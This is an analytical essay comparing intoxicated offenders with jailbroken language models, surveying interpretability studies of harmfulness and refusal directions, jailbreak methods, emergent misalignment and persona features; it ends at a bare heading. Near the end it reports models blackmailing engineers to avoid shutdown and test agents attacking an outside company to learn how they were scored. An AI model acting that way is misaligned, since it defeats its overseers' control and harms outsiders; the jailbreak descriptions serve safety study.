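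Intoxicants can also lead to violence without creating or releasing a desire. In January 2016 Simon Taj, a chronic user of drink and drugs, mistook an electrician's equipment for parts of a bomb and nearly killed him with a tyre lever. According to Crombag and colleagues, the Court of Appeal accepted that no intoxicant was active in Taj's body at the time, but attributed the delusion to his earlier drinking and drug-taking. They doubt that anyone can sharply separate such a psychosis from mental illness. Whatever caused the delusion, Taj's wish to stop a bomber was ordinary, and it became dangerous because he falsely believed he had found one.

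### How people judge intoxicated offenders

People judge what a drunken act reveals without this evidence. An old saying holds that there is truth in wine, but people also excuse a friend by saying it was the drink talking. Galoni, Goldsmith and Hershfield (2021) argue in *When Does Intoxication Help or Hurt My Case?* that which view people take depends on whether the crime looks emotional. People believe that alcohol makes emotions harder to control, so they blame the drink for a crime of passion but not for a calculated one.

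The researchers first examined survey data on 1,591 American federal prisoners, treating violent crimes as the emotional ones. Violent offenders who had been drinking had an average sentence of 8.0 years, compared with 12.4 years for those who had not. For non-violent crimes the averages were 8.8 and 8.3 years, a difference that was not statistically significant. The gap for violent crimes is large, but only 67 of the violent offenders had been drinking, and the analysis left out life sentences. Violent crimes committed sober may also be better planned or do more damage, and the researchers could not control for that.

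Their experiment avoids some of these problems by keeping the crime the same. They told 296 people about Mark, a finance chief who embezzles a million dollars, and varied whether he was drunk and whether he had argued with his boss that day. Participants rated, from 1 to 7, their agreement that Mark "didn't really mean to commit the crime" because of his condition. After an argument, average agreement was 2.6 if he was drunk and 1.5 if he was sober. Without one, the averages were 2.1 and 1.7, and the difference was not significant.

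So drunkenness softened the judgment mainly when the crime seemed emotional, but even then most people thought that Mark had meant it. The researchers treat the answers as judgments about his character, although they asked about something closer to intent. A participant who believed that Mark fully intended the theft but was acting out of character would have no good way to say so on the scale.

In a further study, Galoni and colleagues found that this softening disappeared when the harm was unambiguous, as in murder, and that participants then wanted a longer sentence for the drunk offender. An assault on an unconscious boy is presumably also unambiguous harm. However, all these offenders had chosen to drink, so the findings may not apply to a man who says that somebody drugged him.

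People's own values affect these judgments too. In *Value Judgments and the True Self*, Newman, Bloom and Knobe (2014) found that observers are more likely to see a person's "true self" in behaviour they themselves consider good than in behaviour they consider bad. The pattern held whether the behaviour came from a belief or a feeling, so people were not simply assuming that feelings lie deeper than beliefs.

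Since almost everyone condemns Kingston's desire, this tendency would lead people to see his restraint as his true self and the drug as suppressing it. A reader who believes that intoxication reveals the true self would conclude the opposite from the same facts. Neither conclusion shows what a sedative does to a person's desires.

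## What a jailbreak changes inside a language model

We cannot tell from a drugged man's conduct whether his urge grew stronger or his restraint weakened, and nobody can look inside him to check. Researchers can look inside a language model if its developer has published the parameters. They can record the model's activity while it processes a request, compare this with its activity on other requests, and alter that activity to see the effect. They have studied several kinds of jailbreak this way, with different results.

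### Four things an outsider can alter

Some jailbreaks alter *the facts the model is given*. They make a harmful purpose look legitimate, or put the request in a form that makes the harm hard to recognise. The model is then in a similar position to a pharmacist who fills a forged prescription.

In other jailbreaks, the outsider changes *the role the model is assigned* by describing a character or a fictional setting and asking for an answer that fits it. The harmful request itself may be stated openly.

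A jailbreak can also weaken the model's tendency to refuse without supplying a false fact or role. Some jailbreaks do this with strings of characters that mean nothing to a human reader, which a computer program found by trial and error. Researchers can get a similar effect by suppressing part of the model's activity while it runs.

Someone with a copy of the model can instead change its weights (also called parameters), usually by training it further to undo its refusals.

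These categories overlap, since a role-play may also contain false facts. We can also know what the outsider changed without knowing what happened inside the model. A fictional setting might make the request look harmless, or it might leave the harm recognisable and only make refusal less likely.

### Why safety training leaves gaps

The early explanations relied mainly on how models behave. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026), by Zhu, Wang and colleagues, recounts two that Alexander Wei, Nika Haghtalab and Jacob Steinhardt offered in 2023. The first is *competing objectives*. Developers train a model both to follow instructions and to refuse harmful ones, and an input can make these aims conflict so that the model follows a harmful instruction. The second is *mismatched generalisation*. A model may have learned to read an obscure language or a code in pretraining,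 but its refusals may not carry over if its safety training contained few examples in that form.

If jailbreaks work because of competing objectives, refusal normally holds back the model's tendency to do what users ask, not a desire like Kingston's.

*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024), by Xiangyu Qi and colleagues, argues that safety training can shape mainly the first few words of a reply, a problem it calls *shallow safety alignment*. If a model has mostly learned to open with a refusal, little may stop it from completing a harmful request once its reply has begun cooperatively.

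Neither explanation establishes whether the model represented the request as harmful, and counting refusals can't establish it either. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026), a study of encoded requests, points out that a jailbreak might damage the model's representation of harm, or leave it intact and disrupt only how the model uses it. Better safety data might repair a damaged representation, but if the representation is intact, the fix would be to connect it better to refusal. The researchers tried to determine which had happened with their own prompts by taking a measurement inside the model, but they withdrew the result.

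### Scoring what a model registers

A model processes text in layers. At each layer, it represents every token (a word or piece of a word) as a list of thousands of numbers. This list, written *h*, is the model's activity for that token at that layer.

To find the pattern that goes with a concept such as harmfulness, researchers run the model on a few hundred harmful requests and a few hundred harmless ones. They average the activity for each group and subtract:

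v = (average h for harmful requests) − (average h for harmless requests)

The result, *v*, is a *direction*, which researchers usually scale to a length of 1. To score a new request, they take the *dot product* of its activity with the direction, multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the results:

score = h · v = h₁v₁ + h₂v₂ + … + hₙvₙ

The score is high when the activity shifts in the same direction as it does for harmful requests. This is only a correlation, so researchers also *steer* the model by adding a multiple of *v* to its activity as it runs, then check whether its behaviour changes.

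*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) applied this method to refusal. In each chat model studied, it found one direction that was necessary and sufficient for refusal. The models normally refused nearly all of a set of 100 harmful requests, but refused far fewer when the researchers suppressed that direction. When the researchers added it, the models refused harmless requests too. The direction looks very like a restraint that somebody can switch off. *JailbreakLens* (2024) similarly found that every jailbreak it tested weakened the parts of the model's activity associated with refusing and strengthened those associated with agreeing.

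Later work complicated the claim about a single direction. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 11 categories of refusal, including those where the request is unsafe, the model lacks an ability, or the question is too vague. Each category had its own direction, and suppressing one left other components of refusal in place. But steering along any of them had much the same effect on behaviour, which the researchers attribute to a shared core. Arditi's team therefore seems to have been wrong that there is only one direction, but roughly right that a simple intervention can change refusal as a whole.

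A more serious ambiguity affected the comparison with Kingston. Arditi and colleagues had found their direction by contrasting harmful requests with harmless ones. The models generally refused the harmful requests and answered the others, so the direction might have tracked the harm, the refusal or both. If recognising harm and refusing were the same thing inside a model, no jailbreak could remove the refusal and leave the recognition, and a jailbreak would be a poor match for Kingston's spiked drink.

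### Harmfulness and refusal as separate signals

In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) distinguished harmfulness from refusal by studying harmful requests that a model answers and harmless requests that it refuses. Llama 3, for example, refused to tell a user the easiest way to "sever" his employment with a company.

They used three open chat models with seven or eight billion parameters: Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen 2. In each model they took one reading at the last token of the user's request and another after the fixed markers that end the user's turn and cue the reply. Without these markers, Llama 3's refusal rate on harmful requests fell from 96% to 59%. The rates for the other two models fell less.

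Their harmfulness score is a variation on the dot product. It uses *cosine similarity*, which is the dot product of two lists after scaling both to length 1:

harmfulness score = average over all layers of [similarity to the typical harmful request − similarity to the typical harmless request]

A positive score means the activity is closer to that for harmful requests. The refusal score is calculated in the same way from the later reading, using typical refused and accepted requests.

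At the end of the request, the mishandled cases grouped mainly by whether they were harmful, so a harmful request that the model went on to answer was still grouped with other harmful requests. After the markers, the mishandled cases grouped mainly by whether the model refused.

The researchers then steered the models. Adding the harmfulness direction made Llama 3 refuse up to 94% of harmless requests, and adding the refusal direction made it refuse all of them. The harmfulness direction had a much weaker effect in the other two models. Since both directions could produce refusals, Zhao and colleagues needed a task in which the directions would have opposite effects. They asked the model whether a request could cause harm, and told it to answer "Certainly" if so and "No" if not. Steering a harmless request along the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while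 steering it along the refusal direction generally left the answer at "No".

This is good evidence about the harmfulness direction. Steering along it had made a model decline requests, but here it made the model answer "Certainly", so it cannot simply have pushed the model towards the words of a refusal. The evidence about the refusal direction is weaker, because a push towards saying "No" might hide a change in how the model represented the request. The same doubt applies to the reverse test, in which the researchers steered harmful requests away from refusal and the model still answered "Certainly".

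### A worked example with invented scores

Suppose a model's activity consisted of two numbers, with a harmfulness direction of (0.6, 0.8) and a refusal direction of (0.8, −0.6). These directions are at right angles, so the activity's score along either one can change without affecting its score along the other. A study like Zhao's would measure the two scores at different points in the input, but this example needs only one point.

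Request A contains a jailbreak and produces the activity (0.62, 0.66):

- harmfulness = 0.62 × 0.6 + 0.66 × 0.8 = 0.9
- refusal = 0.62 × 0.8 − 0.66 × 0.6 = 0.1

Request B contains a different jailbreak and produces (0.20, 0.10):

- harmfulness = 0.20 × 0.6 + 0.10 × 0.8 = 0.2
- refusal = 0.20 × 0.8 − 0.10 × 0.6 = 0.1

The table adds two requests without jailbreaks for comparison. All the scores are invented.

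| Request | Harmfulness | Refusal | Model's response | What it resembles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, no jailbreak | 0.9 | 0.8 | Refuses | Restraint working normally |
| A: harmful, jailbroken | 0.9 | 0.1 | Answers | Disinhibition |
| B: harmful, jailbroken | 0.2 | 0.1 | Answers | A mistake of fact |
| Harmless, but with a violent word in it | 0.1 | 0.8 | Refuses | Excessive caution |

The model answers both A and B, and their refusal scores are identical, so neither the responses nor the refusal scores distinguish them. Only the harmfulness score suggests that the model represented the harm in A but not in B.

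The man in the earlier example had an urge of 3 held back by a restraint of 5, but neither score in this table measures an urge. Request A resembles disinhibition in that a restraint failed after the harm had registered, but it does not show that the failure released a desire to do harm.

### How real jailbreaks score

Zhao and colleagues also turned their harmfulness score into a detector that flags any request with a positive score. They ran it on prompts that had already jailbroken each model, so the share it flagged shows how often the model still represented the request as harmful.

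| Type of jailbreak | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Qwen 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-found strings | 100% | 91% | 100% |
| Ready-made templates around the request | 100% | 100% | 53.5% |
| Persuasive rewording | 41.6% | 65% | 75% |

The machine-found strings mostly behave like request A, suppressing refusal but leaving the harmfulness score positive. Persuasive rewording has more mixed effects, and on Llama 2 most of these jailbreaks look like request B. A low score may be correct in these cases, because the reworded request may really ask for something milder. With the templates, the harmfulness score stayed positive every time in both Llama models but only about half the time in Qwen 2, so the same type of jailbreak can affect models differently.

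Altering the weights produced a pattern like request A's, at least in the one form tested, which was retraining models on between 50 and 400 examples of compliance with harmful requests. The retrained models accepted harmful requests that were not among the examples, but their harmfulness scores on these requests hardly changed. Other retraining can change much more than refusal, including the persona a model presents.

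Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *HARC*, found the same separation of harmfulness and refusal in five families of models, but it was clear only in the later layers. Around the twelfth layer of Llama 3.1, the two directions were closely aligned. The researchers also compared three jailbreaks on Llama 3.1. Assigning the model a persona lowered the refusal score but left the harmfulness score high. Hiding the request in computer code lowered both scores. Having another language model reword the request lowered the harmfulness score below zero but raised the refusal score. The patterns were similar on Qwen 2.5.

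In that last result, the model answered despite a high refusal score before the reply. Such a score makes refusal more likely but does not guarantee it.

Chua and colleagues also measured activity during the first 32 tokens of the reply. The harm registered again, strongly after the persona and the rewording and moderately after the computer code. So even where a jailbreak had misled the model about the request, the model registered harm in its own answer and kept writing. This is similar to the man who took the wrong coat noticing another man's name in the collar halfway home and walking on. The result fits Qi's point that safety training mainly shapes how a reply begins. But a score taken while the model is producing harmful text may show only that the text is about something harmful.

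If the problem is a weak connection between recognising harm and refusing, strengthening that connection should make attacks less successful. Chua and colleagues trained models so that the two signals rose together, and the average success rate of attacks fell by more than three-quarters. Their training also included direct practice at refusing, so the stronger connection may not explain the whole drop.

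### A closer look at role-play

In *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026) paired each harmful request with a harmless one on the same topic and in the same grammatical form, then placed both in the same fictional setting. Without the fictional setting, the models refused between 41% and 99% of harmful requests, depending on the model and the set of requests. With it, they refused 10% or less, averaged over four settings.

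They then measured what fraction of the difference in the model's activity between the harmful and harmless versions remained under role-play. In three models, when role-play had overcome refusal, most of the difference remained at the request itself (0.75 to 0.80), but little remained at the point where the reply begins (0.09 to 0.14). When the model still refused despite the role-play, more of the difference remained at that later point (0.26 to 0.30).

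For two of those models, the researchers also removed a standard opening instruction when they added the role-play, and that removal might have contributed to the pattern. The third, Gemma 2, had no such instruction in either condition but showed the same pattern.

To test whether the weak signal mattered, the researchers restored the missing difference at the start of the reply. With the best settings, the models again refused every request. This result overstates the effect, because the researchers chose the settings using the same requests they tested them on. In a stricter test on new requests, they reversed only the internal effect of the fictional scenario, and refusal of harmful requests rose by 14 to 75 percentage points, depending on the model.

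This shows that the change at the start of the reply helps cause the compliance. It does not show that the researchers restored the original restraint, because a working restraint has to distinguish between requests rather than make the model generally reluctant to answer. In Gemma 2, the same intervention raised refusal of *harmless* requests by 87 points, more than the 75-point rise for harmful ones. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) reports a similar difficulty in one small model, where harm could still be read from the model's internal state but adding the harm signal did not restore refusal selectively.

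### What a score cannot show

A harmfulness score may not track harm at all. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained simple classifiers to detect harmful requests from a model's activity. The classifiers were at least 98% accurate on requests like those in training. On unfamiliar sets of requests, their accuracy fell by up to 99 percentage points, though some of the drops were small. The researchers then replaced the harmful content with something innocent and kept the phrasing, so that a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. The classifiers still labeled most of these requests harmful. They also misclassified 40% to 80% of innocent questions with violent vocabulary, such as how to kill a computer process.

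This is a serious challenge, but it doesn't refute the finding that harmfulness and refusal are separate. Wang and colleagues tested trained classifiers, mainly on a model's last layer, whereas Zhao and colleagues compared average patterns across all layers. When the models wrongly refused innocent questions containing violent words, Zhao's score still placed between 79% and 100% of those questions on the harmless side. The harmless examples behind the score included other questions of that kind, which helped. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their detector can fail on unfamiliar material. Chowdhury's matched pairs partly guard against the problem of phrasing, because both requests in a pair have the same form, but the requests still differ in the words that make one of them harmful.

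Another limitation is that most of this evidence comes from open models with seven to 14 billion parameters, and Zhao and colleagues warn that their findings may not hold for larger ones. They describe their work as an existence proof, which shows that the two signals can be separate but does not cover every way models encode them.

Even a perfectly accurate score would show only that the model's activity contains information about harm. Zhao and colleagues call their score the model's "belief" that a request is harmful, a convenient label that implies more than the score shows. An email program can score how likely a message is to be spam without disapproving of spam. The steering experiments also show that a language model uses the information when it answers questions about harm, but it could do so without understanding why harm matters or caring whether it happens. Kingston knew what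 he was doing in a fuller sense than any of these scores can establish for a model.

The scores also don't show why refusal is low. We would expect high harmfulness and low refusal if a jailbreak weakened the default assistant's restraint, but also if it replaced the assistant with a character who recognises harm and doesn't object to it.

### Whether jailbroken models lose competence

Drunk people slur their words and lose track of an argument. If jailbreaks affected models as drink affects people, jailbroken models should answer less well as well as refuse less often.

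That is hard to test on harmful questions, since marking instructions for a bomb takes an expert in bombs. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, used harmless questions with known answers. They made models refuse mathematics or biology, jailbroke them and marked the answers. The *jailbreak tax* is the share of accuracy that a jailbroken model loses, counting only the questions it answers:

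jailbreak tax = (original accuracy − jailbroken accuracy) ÷ original accuracy

A model that normally gets 90% right and gets 45% right when jailbroken pays a tax of 50%.

The eight jailbreak methods tested reduced accuracy on mathematics by anywhere from almost nothing to 92%. The worst losses came from methods in which another language model rewords the request. Larger versions of Llama 3.1 did no better than smaller ones, and harder problems did not consistently lead to larger losses. The researchers also tested Claude 3.5 Haiku's existing safety training by rewriting sums so that they appeared to be about bombs or drugs. Jailbreaks got the model to answer, but its accuracy fell by up to 26%.

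Removing a model's tendency to refuse does not seem to cause these drops in performance. A model retrained to stop refusing lost very little accuracy, and Zhao and colleagues report that Arditi's method also left models' abilities intact. The jailbreaks that reduce performance most interfere with the question. Alcohol is different, because it can affect both a man's restraint and his ability to think. A model that answers a garbled question badly is more like a sober man trying to follow instructions over a bad telephone line.

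Zhu and colleagues, at Anthropic, ran 28 jailbreaks on five of the company's Claude models and found that the jailbreak tax shrinks as models improve. The average loss in performance was 33.1% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 7.7% for the more capable Claude Opus 4.6 when it had the most time to reason. This differs from what Nikolić and colleagues found in Llama, perhaps because 19 of the 28 jailbreaks put the request into a cipher. Stronger models decoded the ciphers better, and successful decoding correlated closely with accurate answers. The strongest attack reduced Opus 4.6's performance by only about 2%.

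Models still lost some performance on tasks that need sustained reasoning. In a preliminary trial on a longer task that required the model to take actions, a version of Opus 4.6 trained only to be helpful lost 40% of its performance on average. The main tests used harmless science questions as stand-ins for dangerous ones, so the loss on harmful work could be larger or smaller. On short questions, at least, a capable model can lose its tendency to refuse and remain almost as competent.

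## Whether a model has an intent for a jailbreak to expose

Kingston admitted his desire, so nobody had to infer it from the assault. When a language model answers a harmful request competently while its internal activity still represents the harm, it can look as though the model meant harm all along and safety training had only hidden this. Before concluding that, we need a way to tell whether the model had an aim, and what the aim was.

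### A test for intent

Many researchers avoid the word "intent" in writing about AI. Murray Shanahan, for example, has warned against saying that language models believe, know or intend things. In *The Reasons that Agents Act*, Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) try to define intent precisely enough to test. On their definition, an agent intends an outcome of its act when some other act would suit it just as well if that act were guaranteed to produce the same outcome.

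In one of their examples, Bob burns down his garage to collect the insurance, and the fire destroys Alice's car. He intends to get the payment, because he would leave the garage alone if the insurer were going to pay him anyway. He knows the fire will destroy the car, but he doesn't intend that, because he would still light the fire if the car were going to burn anyway.

Write *a* for what the agent did, *a′* for an alternative, and *U* for how well things turn out by the agent's own standards. The agent intends the outcome if

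expected U from a ≤ expected U from a′, with the outcome fixed as a would have produced it

The full definition also requires the smallest set of outcomes that makes this true. If a woman gives to charity to help people, impress her friends and reduce her tax, and no single reason would have been enough, she intends all three results. She does not intend the newsletter the charity then sends her.

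Suppose a jailbroken model writes a fraudulent email for a user, who sends it to a pensioner and takes her savings. An obliging model might put a value of 10 on satisfying the user and no value on the pensioner's loss. A malicious model might put a value of 10 on her loss and no value on satisfying the user. For either model, writing the email subtracts 1 from the total. These values are invented, and the table assumes that the fraud works.

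| What happens | Value to the obliging model | Value to the malicious model |
|---|---|---|
| It writes the email | 10 − 1 = 9 | 10 − 1 = 9 |
| It declines | 0 | 0 |
| It declines, but the user gets an equally good email elsewhere | 10 | 10 |
| It declines, but the pensioner loses her savings anyway | 0 | 10 |

Both models write the email and intend the user to have it, since the malicious model needs it to cause the loss. They differ only in the last row. If the pensioner were going to lose her savings anyway, the obliging model would still write the email, but the malicious one would have no reason to.

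Real models don't come with a list of values, so Ward and colleagues also give a behavioural version of the test. The experimenter changes the situation so that the outcome will happen whatever the system does, then checks whether the system behaves differently. They instructed GPT-4, an OpenAI model, to get a user to say "banana", and it hinted at a long yellow fruit. It stopped hinting when the user mentioned a banana unprompted, but carried on when the user mentioned an apple. On this test, GPT-4 intended the user to say "banana" and not "apple".

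They also tried a harmful request, in which a user gave GPT-4 instructions in French for making a plastic explosive and asked for an English translation. GPT-4 translated them. When the user added that he already knew how to make the explosive, it declined to translate them. Applied mechanically, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach him how to make it.

Ward and colleagues offer two readings of this result. GPT-4 may not have connected the French text with an explosive until the user named it, in which case it made a mistake of fact and did not intend to teach him. Or it may have known what the text was, and the explicit mention led it to put avoiding harm ahead of being helpful, in which case the teaching may have been intentional. The trial can't separate these readings because the added remark both made the outcome certain and told GPT-4 what the text was about. Measuring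 whether GPT-4 registered the French text alone as harmful might help. Even on the second reading, the result would show only that GPT-4 aimed for the user to understand the text, not whether it intended anyone to get hurt.

The test is also rather easy to pass. Ward and colleagues accept that a very wide range of systems could count as having intent under it. Even a thermostat would pass, because it stops heating a room that a log fire has already warmed. They think the test is more appropriate for systems that adapt to changes as a rational agent would, and that GPT-4 arguably comes close. Passing the test still establishes much less than the jury found about Kingston.

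### Harm as a side effect

A person who foresees harm but doesn't aim at it may still be seriously at fault. In *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms*, Ashton (2021) adapts criminal law's categories to cover such cases. A man who puts a bomb on a plane to collect the insurance directly intends both the payment and the explosion, which is his means to it. He has *oblique intent* to kill the passengers if he believes that their deaths are almost certain once the bomb goes off. Ward's definition covers only direct intent, so under it the deaths are an unintended side effect. Ashton objects in a companion paper, *Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent* (2021), that narrow definitions can excuse unacceptable outcomes this way.

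The obliging model's position is similar to the bomber's, but the case for intent is weaker. The model aims to give the user an email, and the pensioner's loss is far from certain even then, since the user may not send it or she may delete it. At most the model has foreseen a risk, which is closer to recklessness than to intent. Ashton also expects algorithms to do harm more often as a side effect than as an aim.

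One clause in Ashton's definition of direct intent would support a harsher conclusion. Under it, an agent aims at a result if the agent meets the other conditions, such as foreseeing the result, and could have done something less likely to cause it. Almost every harmful answer would then count as aimed at harm, because the model could have refused. By the same reasoning, Bob would have aimed to destroy Alice's car, because he could have left the garage alone. The clause reflects how courts infer a person's aim when they cannot observe it directly, but it is too broad to establish whether a model had a harmful aim for a jailbreak to expose.

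Oblique intent wouldn't supply such an aim either. The bomber has no standing wish to kill passengers and would be equally willing to blow up an empty plane.

### Whose purpose it is

The main difference from the Kingston case is that, in most jailbreaks, the user supplies the harmful purpose as well as the opportunity. Kingston already had his desire when he came to the flat, and Penn supplied the invitation, the opportunity and perhaps the drug. GPT-4 tried to elicit the word "banana" because somebody had instructed it to, and there is no reason to think it would have tried otherwise. Similarly, a model that will write a fraudulent email for one user will normally help the next user recognise one.

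A jailbroken model may still intend a harm even if it takes its purpose from the user. A contract killer may have nothing against his victim, but he intends the death because it is how he earns his fee. His crime shows that he will kill for money, not that he hated the victim. Similarly, even if the model intends the harm, we can't infer that it has a standing desire for it. Its compliance shows that it will carry out this sort of request when somebody makes it in this sort of way.

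Even if Kingston's purpose also came partly from Penn, who suggested the assault, such an invitation would tempt only a man who already had the inclination. To treat the cases as alike, we would need evidence that the model was inclined toward the harm before the user mentioned it.

Some experimental evidence supports distinguishing requested harm from malice. In 2025, Betley and colleagues found that training a model to write insecure computer code can make it malicious on unrelated subjects, an effect they called *emergent misalignment*. According to *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), this broad change disappears if the user in the training examples explicitly asks for insecure code. The code is just as insecure, but the request explains why the model wrote it. Marks and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, compare this to praising a child for playing a bully in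 a school play, which teaches acting rather than bullying.

So practice in supplying harm on request need not make a model generally inclined towards harm. Harm that nobody asked for would be much better evidence of a harmful aim.

### The habit of compliance

A model's counterpart to Kingston's standing desire might be something other than malice. The most benign possibility is the trained habit of doing what users ask, which safety training restrains on some subjects. If a jailbreak exposed only this habit, a model with no safety training should comply with harmful requests but show little malice of its own.

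*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) studied a "helpful-only" version of OpenAI's GPT-4o. Its developers had filtered refusals out of its later training and rewarded it for answering every query. The researchers gave it 44 prompts that might bring out malice, such as asking what it would do as ruler of the world. They counted an answer as misaligned if it showed malicious intent to harm or control people, or promoted illegal or unethical acts. The model's misalignment score was 7%, because of bad behaviour in a few narrow areas, and it showed no general malice.

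The researchers then wrote 6,000 questions in each of several fields, including health, law and car maintenance, and trained models on incorrect answers to them. When asked for quick ways to make money, a version of GPT-4o trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Training on incorrect answers in any of the fields produced broad misalignment, and earlier safety training made no meaningful difference.

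The contrast is good evidence that lacking restraint is different from having ill will, since GPT-4o was mostly not malicious without safety training and could become malicious despite it. But a model that never learned to refuse may differ from one whose refusals somebody has overcome. The helpful-only model did, however, sometimes suggest suicide to vulnerable users who had not asked about it. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI think its unusual training probably caused this. In a separate experiment, they rewarded a reasoning model for bad answers instead of showing it examples. The helpful-only version became substantially more misaligned than the safety-trained one, so a lack of safety training may leave a model easier to corrupt.

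If a jailbreak exposes only a model's habit of compliance, then "exposure" is an accurate word. But the habit is hardly alarming, since developers train it deliberately and advertise it.

### Characters learned in pretraining

A more worrying candidate is the set of villains that a model learned to imitate from its pretraining text. Wang and colleagues looked for them in GPT-4o with a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that breaks a model's activity into many features, few of which are active at once. Theirs had about 2.1 million features. They picked 1,000 that were more active on the test prompts after the bad training than before. Then they steered the original model with each of these in turn to see which ones produced malicious answers.

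The feature with the strongest effect, called the "toxic persona", was most active in pretraining text on quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding it made the original GPT-4o answer in the style of a comically evil character, and subtracting it from the misaligned models reduced their misalignment. The feature was also strongly active on jailbreaks that tell the model to adopt a persona. At least some jailbreaks therefore seem to draw on the same characters as emergent misalignment.

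Later research supports the idea that these characters come from pretraining. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found that harmful training strengthened features for jailbreak personas, deception and manipulation in four open models, and weakened features for the assistant's identity. Steering with a single feature produced misalignment rates of up to 62% in previously well-behaved models. The researchers then searched a million web documents for text matching the features and found recurring stories about villains and domination. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) identified the relevant pattern before training any misaligned model, which improves on work that examined only models that were already misaligned.

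Some doubt that a shift towards villains explains the whole effect. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) explores whether harmful training also damages a model's ability to keep its characters distinct. It proposes retraining a model on harmful examples while preserving the differences between its characters, to see whether the assistant still turns malicious.

These findings come close to showing that the malice was already there, but a novelist can write a convincing poisoner without wanting to poison anyone. On Ward's definition, an agent intends an outcome only if that outcome helps to explain what the agent does. A villain persona that plays no part in a model's ordinary answers doesn't help to explain them, so it gives the model no intent until something activates it. The persona is more like the susceptibility of some patients to gambling when they take dopamine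 drugs than like Kingston's admitted desire.

### The assistant is a character too

If a character counts as the model's real self because it comes from pretraining, the helpful assistant has a similar claim. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, had three open models answer the same 240 questions in 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and recorded their activity. They subtracted the average for the roles from the average for the default assistant:

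Assistant Axis = (average activity as the assistant) − (average activity across the roles)

This gives a direction, like the ones for harmfulness and refusal, and a model's score along it measures how much the model is acting as the assistant. The researchers then added the direction to two *base models*, which had only been pretrained. The base models became more likely to write as therapists, consultants and other helpful people when asked, in effect, to describe themselves. The assistant therefore seems to develop from characters that, like the villains, were in the model before it was trained to be an assistant.

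Lu and colleagues also tested 1,100 jailbreaks that assign the model a harmful persona. Depending on the model, 65.3% to 88.5% of them produced harmful answers, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% for the same questions without the persona. Pushing the models' activity towards the assistant significantly reduced the harmful answers.

Pushing the models towards the assistant character raised refusals only slightly, and only in some of the models. Usually the model still answered but gave harmless advice. For example, Llama 3.3, playing an eco-extremist, recommended vandalism and cyber attacks against polluting businesses. When pushed towards the assistant, it recommended boycotts and reports to regulators. If these jailbreaks only removed a restraint, restoring it should have led to many more refusals. The change looks more like a different character giving advice than the same character holding back.

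The researchers turned this into a safeguard called *activation capping*, which acts only when a model drifts too far from the assistant. With *h* for the activity, *v* for the axis (scaled to length 1) and *τ* for the lowest score allowed, it changes the activity as follows:

new h = h − v × min(h · v − τ, 0)

If the minimum is 5 and the score is 2, the formula adds 3 times *v* and raises the score to 5. If the score is 7, nothing changes. With the best settings, capping cut harmful answers by nearly 60% in the two models tested, without reducing performance on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and other skills.

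Moving away from the assistant character isn't harmful in itself. "Angel" and "demon" are about equally far from it, but a model playing a demon gave more harmful answers. The answers depended on which character the prompt named, which is evidence against a single hidden character behind the assistant. However, a model could have an aim of its own and still play the roles it is given.

### The case for a hidden aim

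The exposure view can draw on what its supporters call the *masked shoggoth* rather than on stock villains. In this picture, which Marks and colleagues describe, the underlying model has aims of its own and plays the assistant only because doing so serves them. The name comes from a monster in H. P. Lovecraft's horror fiction.

A model could have a hidden intent because developers train it by rewarding answers, and an answer can be right for the wrong reason. Ward and colleagues discuss a program that learned a video game in which a coin always lay at the far end of the level. The program seemed to be pursuing the coin, but when researchers put the coin directly in front of it, it ignored the coin and kept running to the end. Its earlier successes were consistent with either aim. Similarly, a model might refuse harmful requests throughout training because refusals scored well, while having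 a quite different aim.

Internal changes can also come before visible ones, so a clean test result doesn't prove that nothing is wrong inside the model. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found that the toxic persona feature became substantially more active when as little as 5% of the training examples were bad, even though the model still scored 0% for misalignment.

Most importantly, models have done harm that nobody requested. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier experiments in which models from several companies faced fictional dilemmas, and some blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down. In July 2026, about 700 OpenAI agents in a test of hacking skills joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company outside the test, though they recognised that this was beyond their assigned tasks. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning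 and collaboration* (2026) concluded that the attack "seemed primarily motivated by" a wish to understand how the test was scored, not to steal the answers. In Ashton's terms, the break-in looks like a directly intended means to passing the test, and no user had given the agents that purpose.

So the borrowed-purpose argument doesn't cover everything that models do. The agents' conduct is better evidence of an aim than a jailbroken answer is, because the request doesn't explain what they did. But it points to an aim of getting a passing score, which is roughly what we would expect training on scored tasks to encourage. Their conduct doesn't suggest that a model that writes a fraudulent email under a jailbreak already wanted to defraud someone.

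Confessions are also weak evidence. Researchers at Anthropic started a reply for Claude Opus 4 with a thought about not revealing its secret goal, then let the model continue. It wrote that the goal was to make paperclips. Marks and colleagues find it extremely implausible that anything in Claude's later training encouraged this. Paperclips are the standard example in stories about AI takeover, so a model completing a sentence about an AI's secret goal would naturally mention them.

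A better test would be to jailbreak the same model in many ways, for users with different purposes, and look for one harmful aim that kept appearing although nobody had asked for it. Researchers could also look for signs of that aim before the jailbreak. None of the studies described here ran such a test. A sufficiently deceptive model might conceal its aim even then, as a defender of the exposure view could object, but in that case the jailbreak would not have exposed the aim.

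### The role-play reply

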